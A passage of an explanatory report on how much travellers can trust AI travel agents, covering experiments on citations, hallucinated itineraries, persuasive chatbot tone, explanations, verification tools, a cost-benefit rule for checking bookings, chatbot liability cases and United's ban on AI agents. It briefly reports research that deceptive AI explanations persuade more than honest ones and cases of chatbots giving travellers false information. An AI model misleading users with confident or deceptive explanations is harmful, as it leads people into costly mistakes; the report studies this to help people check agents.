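The findings about people are more likely to last, because a newer agent makes fewer mistakes but presents them at least as neatly, and its users have the same limited time and knowledge. The Japan task also suggests that supervision is worth the effort when people can catch an error by comparing the agent's choice with something definite, such as a request for hotels under 10,000 yen. A flaw in the internal structure of a plan is visible only to someone who knows how the agent works.

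### Citations that few people check

Citations increase trust, as the previous section mentioned. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some groups got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got random pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

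Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so an agent gains little trust by adding citations beyond the first.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13, which is small enough to be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that random citations did not noticeably reduce trust, although they should have.

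One reason is that people checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, and the experiment did not record whether anyone read the page. When answers had five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 24 of 96 when answers had only one.

People trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations, but the experiment can't show that checking made them more critical, because they chose which answers to check. Suppose someone sees 90 answers that seem plausible, which they would rate 8, and ten that seem odd, which they would rate 6. If they check only the odd ones, the checked answers will average 6 and the others 8, even if checking never changes their mind.

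Ding and colleagues favour the view that doubt leads people to check. They expected this because they regard trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. To test whether checking causes distrust, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants to open the citations.

Two further results suggest that the checks had little effect. People trusted answers whose random citations they had checked about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). People who had found an irrelevant citation also did not trust the next few answers any less. A traveller who finds that one of an agent's links is unrelated to the hotel has good reason to doubt the other links, but these participants don't seem to have reasoned that way.

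The experiment measured only how much people said they trusted the answers. It didn't record which answers were right, so it can't show whether relevant citations made trust more accurate.

### When travellers know about the errors

In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) studied false information in travel plans directly. In their first experiment, 1,004 students at a Spanish university imagined planning three days in Barcelona. They all saw screenshots of ChatGPT's suggestions for places to visit, a restaurant and a route to the Sagrada Família.

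About half the participants also saw a note saying that two sights described as close together were not, that the restaurant did not exist and that the route was inadvisable. These participants did not have to find the errors themselves, so the experiment tests how people react to errors they already know about, not whether they would notice them.

The group that saw the note about the errors rated the information's accuracy only somewhat lower, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.5 in the other group. Knowing about the errors also lowered trust in ChatGPT, which made people less willing to follow the itinerary. But once the analysis accounted for perceived accuracy, usefulness and trust, knowing about the errors had no significant direct effect on that willingness.

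This may be more reasonable than it looks, because a known error is often easy to fix. Someone who learns that a restaurant doesn't exist can eat elsewhere and keep the rest of the plan. The students also weren't spending money or taking the trip, so errors in the plan wouldn't affect them.

In the second experiment, 241 students saw similar screenshots and then read a message about how a friend's trip, planned with ChatGPT, had turned out. In one version, the friend found the restaurant closed and had trouble with the public transport directions. In the other, the restaurant was open and the journey went smoothly. Willingness to follow the itinerary averaged 3.3 out of 7 after the bad outcome and 4.9 after the good one.

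Rejón-Guardia and colleagues also argue that false information does extra damage when it leads to a bad outcome. They call this interaction significant, but its p-value is 0.183, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment gives good evidence that bad outcomes put people off, but much weaker evidence that combining them with false information does extra damage.

Judging an agent by how trips turn out can mislead travellers, because a plan with false opening hours may work by luck and a sound one may fail because of a strike. The three Lisbon travellers can learn something about the agent's general reliability from a friend's successful trip, but very little about whether their own museum opens at 10:00.

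### A change of tone

An agent can also win customers without changing what they can check. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Tern, a commercial travel-planning website. Tern's GPT-4o chatbot helped people revise an itinerary or answered questions about the destination. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 282 users to one of three versions of the chatbot. They told one to be enthusiastic, like a charming hotel concierge, and to use emojis, told another to be neutral and expressionless, and gave the third no instructions about tone.

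| Tone | Users | Bought a subscription | Clicked a partner's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 86 | 13 (15%) | 17 (20%) |
| Neutral | 105 | 15 (14%) | 21 (20%) |
| No instruction | 91 | 5 (5%) | 18 (20%) |

People were nearly three times as likely to subscribe when the chatbot had instructions about tone, but there were only 33 subscribers in total, so the true effect could be much smaller. The effect is also hard to explain, because there is no sign that the enthusiastic version drew more subscribers than the expressionless one, as it should have if charm were the cause. The enthusiastic version did lead people to write messages about 11 words longer on average.

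The users were real customers who spent their own money and didn't know they were in an experiment. That makes this study more realistic than the others, but it measured purchases, not trust, and nobody assessed whether the plans were good. Subscribing also gave users continued access to the itinerary and chatbot, so it isn't the same as booking the trip.

The results still give companies a reason to be careful about using sales to measure success. Subscriptions rose from 5% to 15% with the addition of a sentence or two of hidden instructions about tone, which gave users no new way to find a wrong opening time or a missing hotel. A manager who saw only the increase might conclude that customers had come to trust the plans more. If a company adds sources and a friendlier tone in the same update, it can't tell from its sales figures which of them people responded to.

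### Empty explanations and the feeling of understanding

A reason can persuade people even when it contains no information. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised this to 93%. Giving a real reason, being in a rush, had almost the same effect, with 94% agreeing.

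The empty reason no longer made a difference when the request was bigger. With 20 pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. People seem to pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake. If so, travellers might accept "We picked this café because it suits your trip" without thinking, and examine the same sentence more closely when it is about an £800 hotel. But agreeing to let a stranger use a photocopier is very different from judging whether a computer's answer is correct.

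Experiments with AI have given mixed results. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested programs that sorted items into categories and gave explanations, some of them random. The explanations did not increase the trust people reported in any version, and they reduced trust in the most accurate one. People did not trust a program that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation it gave. However, they could see for themselves that it was sorting items badly, while travellers can seldom see an agent's mistakes before they pay.

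Those explanations did not come from a modern language model, which can argue fluently for almost anything. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also reports that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. Length may also make explanations more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

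*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's account of its own answer is not an explanation, and calls such accounts "exoplanations". It also argues that presenting them as explanations to people who expect one is a dark pattern, a design that tricks users. The paper bases these claims on argument rather than experiment, and they are too sweeping for travel, where people can still use any stated fact they can check.

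Explanations can also make people overestimate how much they understand, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. A paper by He and colleagues cites later work that found a similar illusion among users of AI explanations.

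The exam experiment shows how this feeling can affect people's verdicts. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer:

| Rating of the full reasoning | Answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 87% | 56% |
| Not helpful | 36% | 67% |

When people felt they had followed the reasoning, they accepted nearly every answer, although only half of all the answers were right. They judged answers more accurately when the reasoning had not helped them. The model's reasoning may have been harder to follow on the problems it got wrong, which would make confusion a useful warning sign, so this result doesn't show that confusing explanations are good for people.

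People found the one-sided arguments most helpful, with 83% of responses favourable, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a separate model wrote those arguments after the first model had answered, so they could not have shown how the first model reached its answer. Users may therefore prefer the explanation that has least to do with how an agent made its choice.

Travellers can test whether they understand an agent's choice of hotel by asking what would have made it choose another. Someone who has read that the hotel is "central and well reviewed" may feel well informed but be unable to answer. A traveller who knows that the agent preferred it because it was £60 cheaper than the next one within 1 km of the metro can work out which new price would change the choice and look for it.

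### Evidence that checking can help

The user studies of VeriPlan and AlterAtlas, like the citation and itinerary experiments, measured only what people felt or thought, so they can't show whether checking helps people tell whether the AI is right.

Studies that recorded what people did provide better evidence. Drawn paths reduced overreliance in large mazes, and showing several results reduced it in the data-analysis experiment. Supervising the agent's actions nearly quadrupled the success rate on the Japan trip.

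Sources can also help, despite the citation experiment. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources on hard factual questions. According to Palod and colleagues, it found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. The effect of sources here is closer to that of aid B than that of aid A.

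When people saw neither sources nor an explanation, they agreed with 78% of the model's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, and were more confident about the wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so this reversal wouldn't be typical of ordinary questions. But a false claim can be more plausible than a true one. A traveller, for example, might find it easier to believe that a museum opens at 10:00 every day than that it closes on the first Tuesday of the month.

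Plain statements of uncertainty are another promising aid. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* distinguishes two problems. The first is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities. The second is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both problems shrank when the researchers reworded explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

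An AI travel agent might write "I could not confirm the winter opening hours" instead of stating them as fact. This helps only if the agent's uncertainty predicts its errors well. A false opening time stated confidently would be more likely to mislead users who had learned to rely on how sure the agent sounds.

Even with good evidence, people can be too sure of their verdicts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with help from retrieved evidence, AI explanations or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 whether their verdict was right or wrong. Without help, they were much less confident. They were less confident with explanations than with retrieved evidence, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

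Other tools are designed to make checking quicker. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them as the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms. In one example, the user sees that the agent searched the wrong location, corrects it on the page and gets the right results. With an ordinary link, the user might land on the website's front page and have to repeat the search to find the mistake.

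In 96 records of agents at work, an average run had about 12 steps, but only three were needed to verify the answer, so HANSEL can leave out most steps. When 14 people tried the tool, they finished tasks faster and with less effort. That comparison covered only the tasks they completed correctly, so it doesn't show whether HANSEL helped more checks succeed.

HANSEL also found only 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary. If a missing page showed the agent searching for two travellers instead of three, the rest of the evidence would still look sound.

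## Deciding what to check before an agent books

No set of checks catches everything, and each check takes time. A traveller could spend a whole evening checking the Lisbon plan or approve it in two seconds, so they need to decide which checks to make before paying.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making if

chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has the wrong date, airport or passenger name on the Lisbon flights. Three replacement tickets at short notice would cost £900, and a careful look at the booking would catch 80% of such mistakes. On average, the check saves

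5% × 80% × £900 = £36.

If the check takes ten minutes, it costs £2.50 for someone who values their time at £15 an hour. It would be worth doing for anyone who values their time at less than £216 an hour.

Few travellers know how often their agent gets flights wrong, but they can work out how rare mistakes would have to be for the check to waste their time:

£2.50 ÷ (80% × £900) ≈ 0.35%, or about one booking in 290.

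Anyone who thinks mistakes are more common than that should check, even without a better estimate.

The loss avoided by a check is how much more the mistake would cost if it were found later. If the airline corrects a misspelt name for £20, the loss avoided is £20, not the price of a new ticket.

### Ranking the parts of the Lisbon plan

The table applies the rule to six parts of the trip. The figures are invented, and each check has an 80% chance of catching a mistake.

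| Item | Can the travellers undo a mistake later? | Loss | Chance of a mistake | Expected saving | Cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight dates, airports and names | Rarely without paying | £900 | 5% | £36.00 | £2.50 (10 min) |
| Dates and address of a non-refundable hotel | No | £800 | 4% | £25.60 | £2.50 (10 min) |
| Walks longer than 1 km | Only by taking taxis | £100 | 20% | £16.00 | £1.25 (5 min) |
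| Timed palace tickets | Usually not | £60 | 15% | £7.20 | £1.25 (5 min) |
| One traveller's passport | Not at the airport | £600 | 1% | £4.80 | £0.75 (3 min) |
| Restaurant for lunch | Yes, by eating elsewhere | £5 | 20% | £0.80 | £1.25 (5 min) |

Every check is worth making except the last, the restaurant. It is one of the things most likely to be wrong, but a mistake there costs almost nothing. Someone with only 15 minutes should choose checks by the saving per minute, which puts the walks (£3.20) ahead of the hotel (£2.56).

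Passports are easy to forget because they aren't part of the itinerary. Portugal requires a British passport to be less than ten years old on arrival and valid for at least three months after the visit. The agent may not know when any of the three passports expires.

Deep Arrival's *Travel AI Trust Surveys Point to a Verification Gap* gives similar advice without the arithmetic. It recommends using AI freely where mistakes would do little harm, and checking entry rules, prices, opening hours, accessibility and booking terms with whoever controls them. For example, an airline sets its own baggage allowance, but a government decides who may enter the country. Deep Arrival is a small travel site and reports no test of this routine, though the advice follows from the rule above.

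### Who should make each check

The traveller doesn't have to do all the checking. Four parties can share it, and they are good at different things.

| Who checks | Does well | Cannot do well |
|---|---|---|
| The travellers | Notice what doesn't suit them, such as a 1.4 km walk | Compare hundreds of fares |
| The agent | Look up many facts again, at no cost to the travellers' time | Notice its own misreading of the request |
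| A separate program | Apply the same rules every time, such as totals, dates and slack | Test a rule that nobody wrote down |
| The seller's booking page | Show the price, dates, names and conditions that will apply | Show a better offer from another seller |

Travellers should make their final check on the seller's page, because the booking there is the one they will get. They should compare it with their own request rather than with the agent's summary, since the agent may have made the same mistake in both the summary and the booking.

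An agent's check of itself is weaker evidence because it may repeat the original mistake. Suppose a first check on the flights catches 80% of mistakes. A second check that also catches 80%, and fails for unrelated reasons, would find most of the remaining ones. It would save another

5% × 20% × 80% × £900 = £7.20.

If an agent takes "next Friday" to mean the wrong week and then checks its booking against that same date, it will find nothing wrong. A separate program that receives only the original request and the airline's confirmation has a better chance of catching the mistake.

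Because a self-check takes none of the traveller's time, it seems worth having even if it catches only one mistake in five. It can still do harm if it makes the traveller less careful. If a green tick lowers the traveller's own chance of catching a mistake from 80% to 60%, the two checks together catch at most

1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 68%,

which is worse than the traveller alone. The redesigned activity record described earlier, which left people more confident when they accepted wrong answers, suggests that this risk is real.

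### Approving without reading

The rule also shows that approving by reflex is worth little. If a reflexive approval catches 5% of mistakes, it saves £2.25 on average on the Lisbon flights, compared with £36 for a careful look.

People routinely agree to things they haven't read. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this. A booking screen is much shorter and involves real money, so travellers probably read it more carefully.

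It can be sensible not to read the full terms before booking. Under United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025), anyone who buys a ticket accepts the whole contract, which is more than 230,000 characters long. Reading it would take over two and a half hours, or about £40 of the traveller's time. It makes more sense for the traveller to have an agent find the clauses on cancellation and baggage, and then to read those clauses in the original.

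A good approval screen would show the few details that are expensive to get wrong: the dates with their weekdays, the airports, the passengers' names, the total price and the cancellation deadline. It would also mark anything the agent had changed or assumed.

### Cancellation rights and price holds

Free cancellation reduces the loss from a mistake, so it makes a check before payment less urgent. Suppose the Lisbon hotel offers it, and finding another hotel later would cost £60 more. Checking before payment then saves only

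4% × 80% × £60 = £1.92,

which is less than the £2.50 it costs. The travellers can reasonably book first to secure the room. Once the cancellation deadline passes, however, a mistake costs £800 again, so they still need to check before then. They also need to know whether the hotel refunds money or gives credit, and which time zone the deadline uses.

Hotels often charge more for a flexible rate. Paying an extra £60 just to guard against the agent's mistakes is poor value if they carry a 4% chance of losing £800, because the expected loss is only £32. The flexible rate may be worthwhile for a group whose plans could change for other reasons.

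The US Department of Transportation requires airlines either to hold a seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to refund the full price if the customer cancels within 24 hours, provided the customer books at least seven days before departure. The rule covers flights to, from or within the United States that are booked directly with an airline. Online travel agencies don't have to offer the same terms, so a traveller whose AI agent books through one should check its terms first.

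The London travellers have no such right for their flight to Lisbon. British consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates. Some airlines offer a 24-hour cancellation window or sell a price hold. A £10 hold on the flights would leave £23.50 of the £36 after deducting the fee and ten minutes of checking, so it is worth buying if the fare might disappear before anyone could check it.

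All these arrangements give the traveller more time, but they help only if someone uses some of it to check the booking. The traveller may forget, so a separate program could compare the confirmation with the request soon after booking and warn of any mismatch while cancellation is still free.

### Who pays for an AI system's mistake

Compensation is another possible substitute for checking. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

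Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on its website and, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

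The decision helps travellers, but it doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation and still waited more than a year for the money. Deep Arrival's advice to save a copy of the cancellation terms before an expensive booking is therefore sensible.

The case also concerned an airline's own chatbot. A later Chinese case about a general-purpose chatbot had the opposite outcome. The chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. In a decision reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the user's claim because the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company behind it and the company had taken reasonable care.

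An agent such as Muse or Dots fits neither case exactly, because it acts for the traveller but belongs to a company that isn't selling the flight. If it books the wrong date, the airline has supplied what the agent ordered. A law in force in nearly every US state recognises contracts made by software even when no person reviewed them, so the airline would have a strong argument that the order was valid. The traveller might have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on the provider's terms and local law.

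Companies also write terms for their own AI tools. Under *Delta's AI Terms of Service* (2025), people who use Delta Air Lines' chatbots acknowledge that they have read the terms and agree to them. A court might not enforce every such term against a consumer.

Checking is still worthwhile even with a fairly good chance of compensation. If the Lisbon travellers had a 50% chance of recovering the £900, the ten-minute check would still save them £18 on average.

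### What travellers say they would delegate

Most surveys from 2026 find that people are more willing to get ideas from AI than to let it spend their money. In August, Greetwell (2026), which sells tours, surveyed 1,000 US adults who had taken an overnight leisure trip in the previous year. It asked how much they would trust an AI tool to choose and book something without double-checking it themselves. The share with little or no trust was 68% for flights, 65% for rental cars, 64% for hotels, 63% for local tours and 54% for restaurants.

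The order roughly follows the cost of a mistake, as it should under the rule. But the differences are small given how much more a wrong flight costs than a wrong restaurant.

Expedia, the booking company, surveyed travellers in the US, the UK and India. According to Deep Arrival, YouGov polled 5,700 adults for the survey. Amatriain, Expedia's chief AI and data officer, reports in *The AI Trust Gap* that 53% were comfortable with AI suggesting options, but 66% would not trust it to buy or book anything for them. Amatriain concludes that travellers will keep choosing trusted brands.

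Travellers were more willing in a joint survey by Skift Research, part of a travel publisher, and the consultancy McKinsey. About half would let AI book a flight or hotel, according to webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning*. Deep Arrival describes two other surveys, which covered trust in recommendations rather than booking.

| Survey | Who was behind it | Sample | Result |
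|---|---|---|---|
| Greetwell | Tour seller | 1,000 US leisure travellers | 68% have little or no trust in AI booking a flight unchecked |
| Expedia and YouGov | Booking company | 5,700 adults in three countries | 66% would not trust AI to buy or book |
| Skift Research and McKinsey | Travel publisher and consultancy | Not given in the news report | About 50% would let AI book a flight or hotel |
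| Wunderkind and Skift | Marketing company and travel publisher | Not given in the summary | 24% trust AI travel recommendations |
| Qlik and Censuswide | Data software company and polling firm | 2,001 US adults planning summer trips | 65% trust AI recommendations to some degree |

The last two results come from different populations and use different measures of trust, so they don't necessarily conflict. Deep Arrival points out that trusting something "to some degree" is a much lower bar than simply trusting it.

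Wording probably also explains much of the difference over booking. Greetwell asked about booking without double-checking, while the half who would let AI book in the Skift and McKinsey survey may have pictured themselves approving the order. In that survey, 74% preferred to finalise bookings themselves, so at least 24% must have held both views if everyone answered both questions. When asked what would build their trust, 52% wanted to review and change the details before confirmation, and only 14% said nothing would convince them.

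Fewer people have booked travel with AI than these answers suggest. Only 11% of Greetwell's sample had used AI both to plan a trip and to book something, and webindia123 reports that 16% had completed a booking with an AI tool. Many respondents were therefore predicting how they would feel about something they had never done.

Companies with a commercial interest were behind all of these surveys. Expedia and Greetwell benefit if people distrust general-purpose AI agents and keep booking with established sellers. This doesn't make the results false, and Greetwell explains its sample and question better than most. It is much harder to find surveys of delegation from universities or consumer groups, which don't depend on bookings. The consultancy Deloitte found that 25% of travellers used generative AI to plan trips in summer 2026, up from 15% a year earlier, but that figure measures use and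 is weak evidence about delegation.

Greetwell also found that, of the 485 people who had used or tried AI for travel, 55% reported at least one bad recommendation and 16% reported being sent towards something that didn't exist. These figures can't be used as the chance of a mistake in the rule for checking, because they count everyone who ever had a problem, even if it happened only once in 20 trips, and they cover older tools as well as current ones.

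Among people who had met a problem, 21% said their trust had fallen over the past year, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Greetwell rightly warns that this doesn't prove the problems caused the fall. None of these surveys shows whether people's distrust is accurate, because none compares it with how often the agents were wrong.

### United's ban on AI agents

Sellers can also limit what travellers delegate. On November 11, 2026, United announced the restrictions on outside AI agents mentioned in the first section. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, calls this the first such move by a US airline.

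United's new contract forbids passengers to use AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes its definition of an agent, which includes AI-enabled browsers and applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller who reads every detail and gives final approval would therefore still break the contract if an agent made the booking.

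According to Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, United has also reserved the right to cancel such bookings. Checking the itinerary cannot remove this risk, because even if the dates and price are correct, the airline could still refuse the ticket because of how the traveller bought it.

#### United's reasons

United gives security and federal rules as its reasons for blocking AI agents. The security argument is strongest for agents that log in with a customer's password, since they can reach stored payment details and air miles. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, notes that Bank of America had warned its customers a week earlier against sharing passwords with agents. The argument is weaker for an agent that buys a ticket through an approved data connection without logging in to the customer's account.

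Passengers must answer for their own bags at check-in. This is a good reason to keep agents away from that step, but it doesn't explain why an agent can't book the ticket and leave check-in to the passenger.

Commercial interests help explain the wider ban. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want agents to come between the airline and its customers as online travel agencies did, and that automated searches already cost the airline money. Menon (2026) reports in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines are partly worried that AI intermediaries will eventually ask for payment.

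Smalley also quotes Raj Ananthanpillai, founder of the identity-verification company Trua, who thinks blocking agents only "delays the inevitable" and favours verified identity tokens. An airline could use such a token to confirm whom an agent represents without receiving a shared password. Ananthanpillai's company would benefit from the use of tokens, but they address the security problem more directly than a ban on all agents does.

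#### What agents can still compare and complete

The effect on searching is less clear than the effect on booking. The clause that Schlappig quotes prohibits making and changing tickets, although its definition of an agent also mentions searching. Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that the airline's updated terms let search engines index its public pages but require written permission for AI agents. The terms also bar companies from using United's data to support AI answers.

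An agent that follows these terms may therefore be able to identify the routes United flies but not compare its current fares. This doesn't affect the three travellers, because United doesn't fly between London and Lisbon. But someone flying from Chicago to Denver, both major United hubs, could miss a large share of the available flights, so a good agent would name the airlines it had left out.

Other US airlines have different arrangements. Cross reports that Southwest lets ChatGPT users browse its flights before they continue to its website. Delta's own assistant can complete bookings for customers who log in, but Delta has no partnership that would let ChatGPT or Muse book directly. An airline's assistant should have good information about that airline's seats and rules, but the airline has little reason to have it mention a competitor's cheaper flight.

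For a trip that might involve United, the simplest approach is for travellers to let the agent plan the rest and to search and book on United's website themselves. This takes a few extra minutes, but they see the airline's own price and conditions before paying, and booking directly gives them the protection of the US 24-hour rule.
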